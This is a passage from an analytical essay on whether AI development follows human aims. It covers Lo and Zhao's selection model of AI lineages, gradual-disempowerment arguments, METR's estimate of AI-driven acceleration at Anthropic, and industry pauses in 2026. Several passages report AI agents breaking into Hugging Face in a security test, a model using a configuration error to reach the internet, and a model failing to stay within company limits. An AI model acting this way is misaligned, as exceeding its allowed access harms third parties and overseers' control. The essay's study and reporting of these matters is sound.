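If the answer is negative, no copies help, and if it is more than 1, they all do. The first term is the *hedge*, the value of helping as insurance. The second is *leakage*, which reduces *f* because people restore some unhelpful copies by mistake. The third is *substitution*, which reduces it because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people. With the same shock probability and cost as before, the formula gives:

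| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a fraction of human repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Copies that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20% | 5.4% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 20% | 5.4% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | above about 0.134 | 20% | 5.4% | over 14.5% | 0 |

Dependence alone, which was Butler's reason for optimism, does not produce helpful behaviour in this model. A lineage that can't repair itself at all still has no helpful copies if targeting accuracy is below about 0.855. Similarly, a café owner who lives entirely off passing tourists gains nothing by cooking well if they choose cafés at random.

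Helpful copies make humanity richer and so better able to repair machines. This doesn't matter either, because every lineage gets that benefit, including those that did nothing to produce it.

### What the result depends on

The assumption that people give no rewards in normal times greatly affects the results. Suppose people reward helpful copies with the same accuracy of 0.95, and each reward is worth 5% of a copy's normal resources. With no self-repair, the share of helpful copies rises from 14.6% to about 31%. If the reward is worth 10%, every copy helps. People already pay for useful AI, so the version with rewards may be closer to present conditions. But customers pay for what is useful to them, and that can harm other people.

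Lo and Zhao also assume that copies in a lineage act independently, so that some help while others do not. If all copies do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risks, and selection produces either complete helpfulness or none. With a targeting accuracy of 0.95 and the other numbers in the table, it produces no helpfulness. Assuming independence is a serious limitation because copies of one model have the same weights and may often behave alike.

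The shocks are another weak point. They have to hit a whole lineage at once and destroy every copy that nobody restores. Lo and Zhao acknowledge they have no record of such events to estimate how often they happen. If shocks were half as common, the hedge in the table would be 10% instead of 20%.

Even if these assumptions hold, the lineages may not remain dependent on people. When putting resources into self-repair protects a lineage better than putting the same amount into helping people, selection shifts all of those resources to self-repair. Growth in the number of copies can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share falls as the total rises. In the third row of the table, helpful behaviour disappears once the number of copies grows by just over a third.

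People may also stop checking which systems deserve repair, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Suppose the people who check choose which systems to repair with an accuracy of 0.95, and the rest choose at random. If systems don't repair themselves, at least 79% of people must check, or no copies help. In the model, people inherit the habit of checking, and selection over generations changes how common it is. In reality, companies and governments are more likely to decide what gets repaired, and they can change a policy in a week.

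Some helpful behaviour may not be enough for people to survive. More than half the copies have to help if an unhelpful copy harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them, and if AI's influence grows without limit as it outnumbers people. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values with no self-repair and no rewards, and enough copies were helpful in 2.4% of them. With a reward of 20% in normal times, that figure rose to 36.4%. They chose the ranges of values for illustration, so these figures are not the odds of human survival.

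A weaker version of Butler's conjecture holds up better. In the model, AI cannot drive the human population to zero if lineages can't repair themselves and human repair capacity disappears as the population shrinks. With fewer people, each shock destroys more of the machines, and the harm to people declines. This protects people from extinction but not from a long period of misery, and it no longer applies once the machines can repair themselves.

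Lo and Zhao also find that human restrictions on AI can encourage helpful behaviour but neither guarantee it nor make it last once the restrictions end.

Most of these results describe where selection eventually leads, which may take a very long time. In three simulated cases, the share of helpful copies typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its final value after restrictions ended. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, during which people would probably replace the machines and the arrangements for repairing them many times.

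## Whether AI development follows human aims, 2025 and 2026

Lo and Zhao's model treats people and AI systems as two populations with separate interests. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues think AI is better understood as a way for people to use information that others have gathered. They compare language models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which have the same function.

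### AI as one more human technology

Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model summarizes human writing much as the price of wheat summarizes what thousands of farmers, millers and dealers know, though none of them knows all of it and the price is not an agent. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot how to unblock a drain is getting advice from plumbers, with their words mixed together. This applies the extension view to a whole society's knowledge. It doesn't imply that the results are harmless, because markets and bureaucracies have also hurt people and needed laws to restrain them.

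James Evans worked on both that paper and the review by Guilbeault and colleagues, which describes AI as a cultural and social technology with dynamics of its own. They report that a language model trained on writing from an earlier period could forecast the arguments political partisans made in later crises, as we would expect if the model summarized how those partisans thought. But people now use the same kind of model to write and converse, which changes the culture that such models summarize. Guilbeault and colleagues think this makes cultures harder to forecast.

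The comparison with libraries fits AI agents less well. Developers also train models by setting them tasks and rewarding success, and what a model learns that way may not appear in any human text. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents took part.

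The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of how people adopted earlier technologies to argue that AI continues the same pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. They think AI can advance quickly at the first stage and still take decades at the last. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until they rearranged their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have large effects.

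They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, still operates, while its competitor Cruise lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and later gave up its robotaxis. But few outsiders can see what an AI company does with a model it has not released, whereas road accidents happen in public. AI companies are also an exception to slow adoption, because they can start using a new model themselves as soon as they have trained it.

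Amigud (2024), in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, treats technology as a proxy for human interests. He points out that every machine has an inventor and an owner, and that people who say "we have AI" confuse access with control. He compares technology to a ball falling through a Galton board, an upright board studded with pins. The ball may bounce left or right, but gravity pulls it down. In this comparison, gravity stands for the surrounding society, with its moral and economic assumptions.

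Amigud uses the Galton board comparison to argue against Ellul's claim that technology is autonomous, but it also gives that claim considerable support. A ball on the board never goes back up, and Amigud predicts that nobody will halt AI. He makes a stronger point about owners, which is that AI can serve human interests without serving everyone's equally.

### When states need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems cannot work without them. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so people mostly make things for other people. If AI systems come to do the work more cheaply,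 people may no longer be needed, which would remove one reason for looking after them, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Suppose these taxes provide 80 of every 100 dollars it raises. If a quarter of the workforce goes on strike for a year, the government loses 20 dollars. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and work brings in only 8 of every 100 dollars, the same strike costs the government 2 dollars.

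Governments also need police and soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Machines that always obey would remove that risk. Officials and judges can apply a harsh law leniently, and software might not. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have ordinary reasons for each replacement of people with machines, such as lower costs, less corruption or the need to match a rival state's army. Elections could continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

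One answer is to tax AI companies and distribute the money, much as Moravec proposed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

Their main present-day evidence is the *rentier state*, which gets its income from sources such as oil instead of taxing its citizens. Its rulers can use the money to keep soldiers and powerful families loyal, and they need everyone else less.

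The best reply to this part of the argument comes from earlier research on oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades instead of comparing oil states with other states at one time. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many oil states were already autocracies when the oil was found, while Norway was a democracy and has remained one. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross answered in 2014 that the result depends on the period, and that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democracies once governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s.

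Even on Andersen and Ross's account, the clearest harm is to countries that were not yet democratic, so established democracies may be safer than the comparison with rentier states suggests. The treatment of pensioners is also encouraging. Most no longer work and few could fight, yet governments are careful not to offend them because they vote. But Norway still needs human police, judges and nurses, and pensioners have children who work, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone, which no country has yet experienced.

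Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, which is relevant to the reproduction view. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems might keep such ideas in circulation even when those communities are gone.

An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and later models were trained on this text. Kulveit and colleagues report that another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. This is better evidence of copying than the personas Lopez collected, many of which came from the same model. But people posted the conversations, and companies now usually adjust their public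 chatbots to suppress the character.

### How much of the work is still human

AI companies have gone unusually far in handing their own work to AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. In June its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it.

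The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". That is compatible with Anthropic's figures, which count lines of code and don't show who decided what the code was for.

Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. The companies made all these claims themselves, but METR has since examined part of the evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

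METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

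The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

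METR's central estimate implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. This assumes that the causes simply add up, and METR's range is wide enough to include a doubling due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

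Even so, the pace surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. If an engineer spends half her time writing code and half waiting for results and deciding what to try next, AI that makes her coding 12 times as fast lets her finish the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

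Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists with research and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes human researchers as still in control, but quotes METR as seeing some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR published its assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement of a company that decided which evidence METR could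 publish.

### Who can slow it down

AI companies can stop work when they want to. OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It also paused training of its most capable models in September, when one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October.

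Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests. These decisions count against the idea that AI companies have no choice in what they do. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI used them to repair its own controls, not to slow the industry.

A company acting alone has more trouble slowing down for long. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research,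 and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it together.

In September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, including rivalry with other companies and with China, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition.

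All this fits Dafoe's argument that competition narrows people's choices. But people may find it convenient to say that competition leaves them no choice, so their companies' actions are better evidence. Google kept going, releasing four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By contrast, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market flotation on record, which suggests that it has some room to slow down.

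On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety, although smaller-scale research continued.

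Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It adds that the company's October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. So the delay is probably real, but only Anthropic decides when it ends.

Amodei also described a rule that could slow AI development more generally. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic does not use it in research on more capable models, though it may use it for safety work. He wants Congress to make every company that trains such a model wait 60 to 90 days.

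The length of the wait matters because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, a company would often finish training its next model before a 90-day wait ended, so it would have to develop that model with an older one's help. A 14-day wait would seldom have that effect. If three longer waits a year each delayed progress by their full length, the total delay would be six to nine months. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only American companies waited, they could lose much of that lead in a year. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models.

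Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to comply with the rules and small ones couldn't. His objection has some force against audits of every specialised model, but less against a waiting period for frontier models, because that would affect only a few companies.

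The American government has relied instead on a voluntary accord, signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The government with the most power over the leading companies has not tried to slow AI down, so the evidence does not show that governments are unable to do so.

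Amodei does not want AI development to stop altogether. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, and he hopes other companies will copy its safety practices. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that building powerful AI to set a good example also encourages rivals to build it faster.

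### What the public wants

Executives, employees and officials are only a few of the people whose aims are at stake. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. But about three quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, and most wanted it to play a part in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. Around six in ten wanted more control over its use in their own lives.

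In a Gallup survey the same spring, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but its result is consistent with Gallup's.

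People elsewhere are less worried on the whole. In 2025, Pew found that a median of 34% of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, and in South Korea only 16% were. All these surveys took place before the break-ins of 2026, and they do not measure how much income or medical progress people would give up for slower AI development.

Chatbot sales are good evidence that people want the product but poor evidence that they want companies to develop AI this fast. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still want the industry to slow down. If she stops using it, she loses a useful tool and AI development carries on as before, though she might affect its pace by voting.

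### Steps that people chose and a pace they did not

Most steps in AI's development have served somebody's aim, such as a programmer's wish to finish early or an investor's hope of profit. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception. OpenAI wanted to test its agents' abilities, but nobody there wanted them to attack another company.

Some AI developers intend the overall result of their work, unlike the writers of chain letters or the makers of Victorian bicycles. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the founders of Mechanize want to automate all work. But several of the people setting the pace of AI development say it is too fast, and in Gallup's survey most Americans put safety rules before speed.

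Many users benefit now, or they would not pay. Neither that nor the current ability to change course answers Kulveit and colleagues, who are concerned with losses that would come later, when people had less power to object. Companies have shown they can stop for weeks, and a government could probably make them wait for months. But if governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue and on AI systems for police and armies, what they could do in 2026 will be a poor guide to what they can do later.
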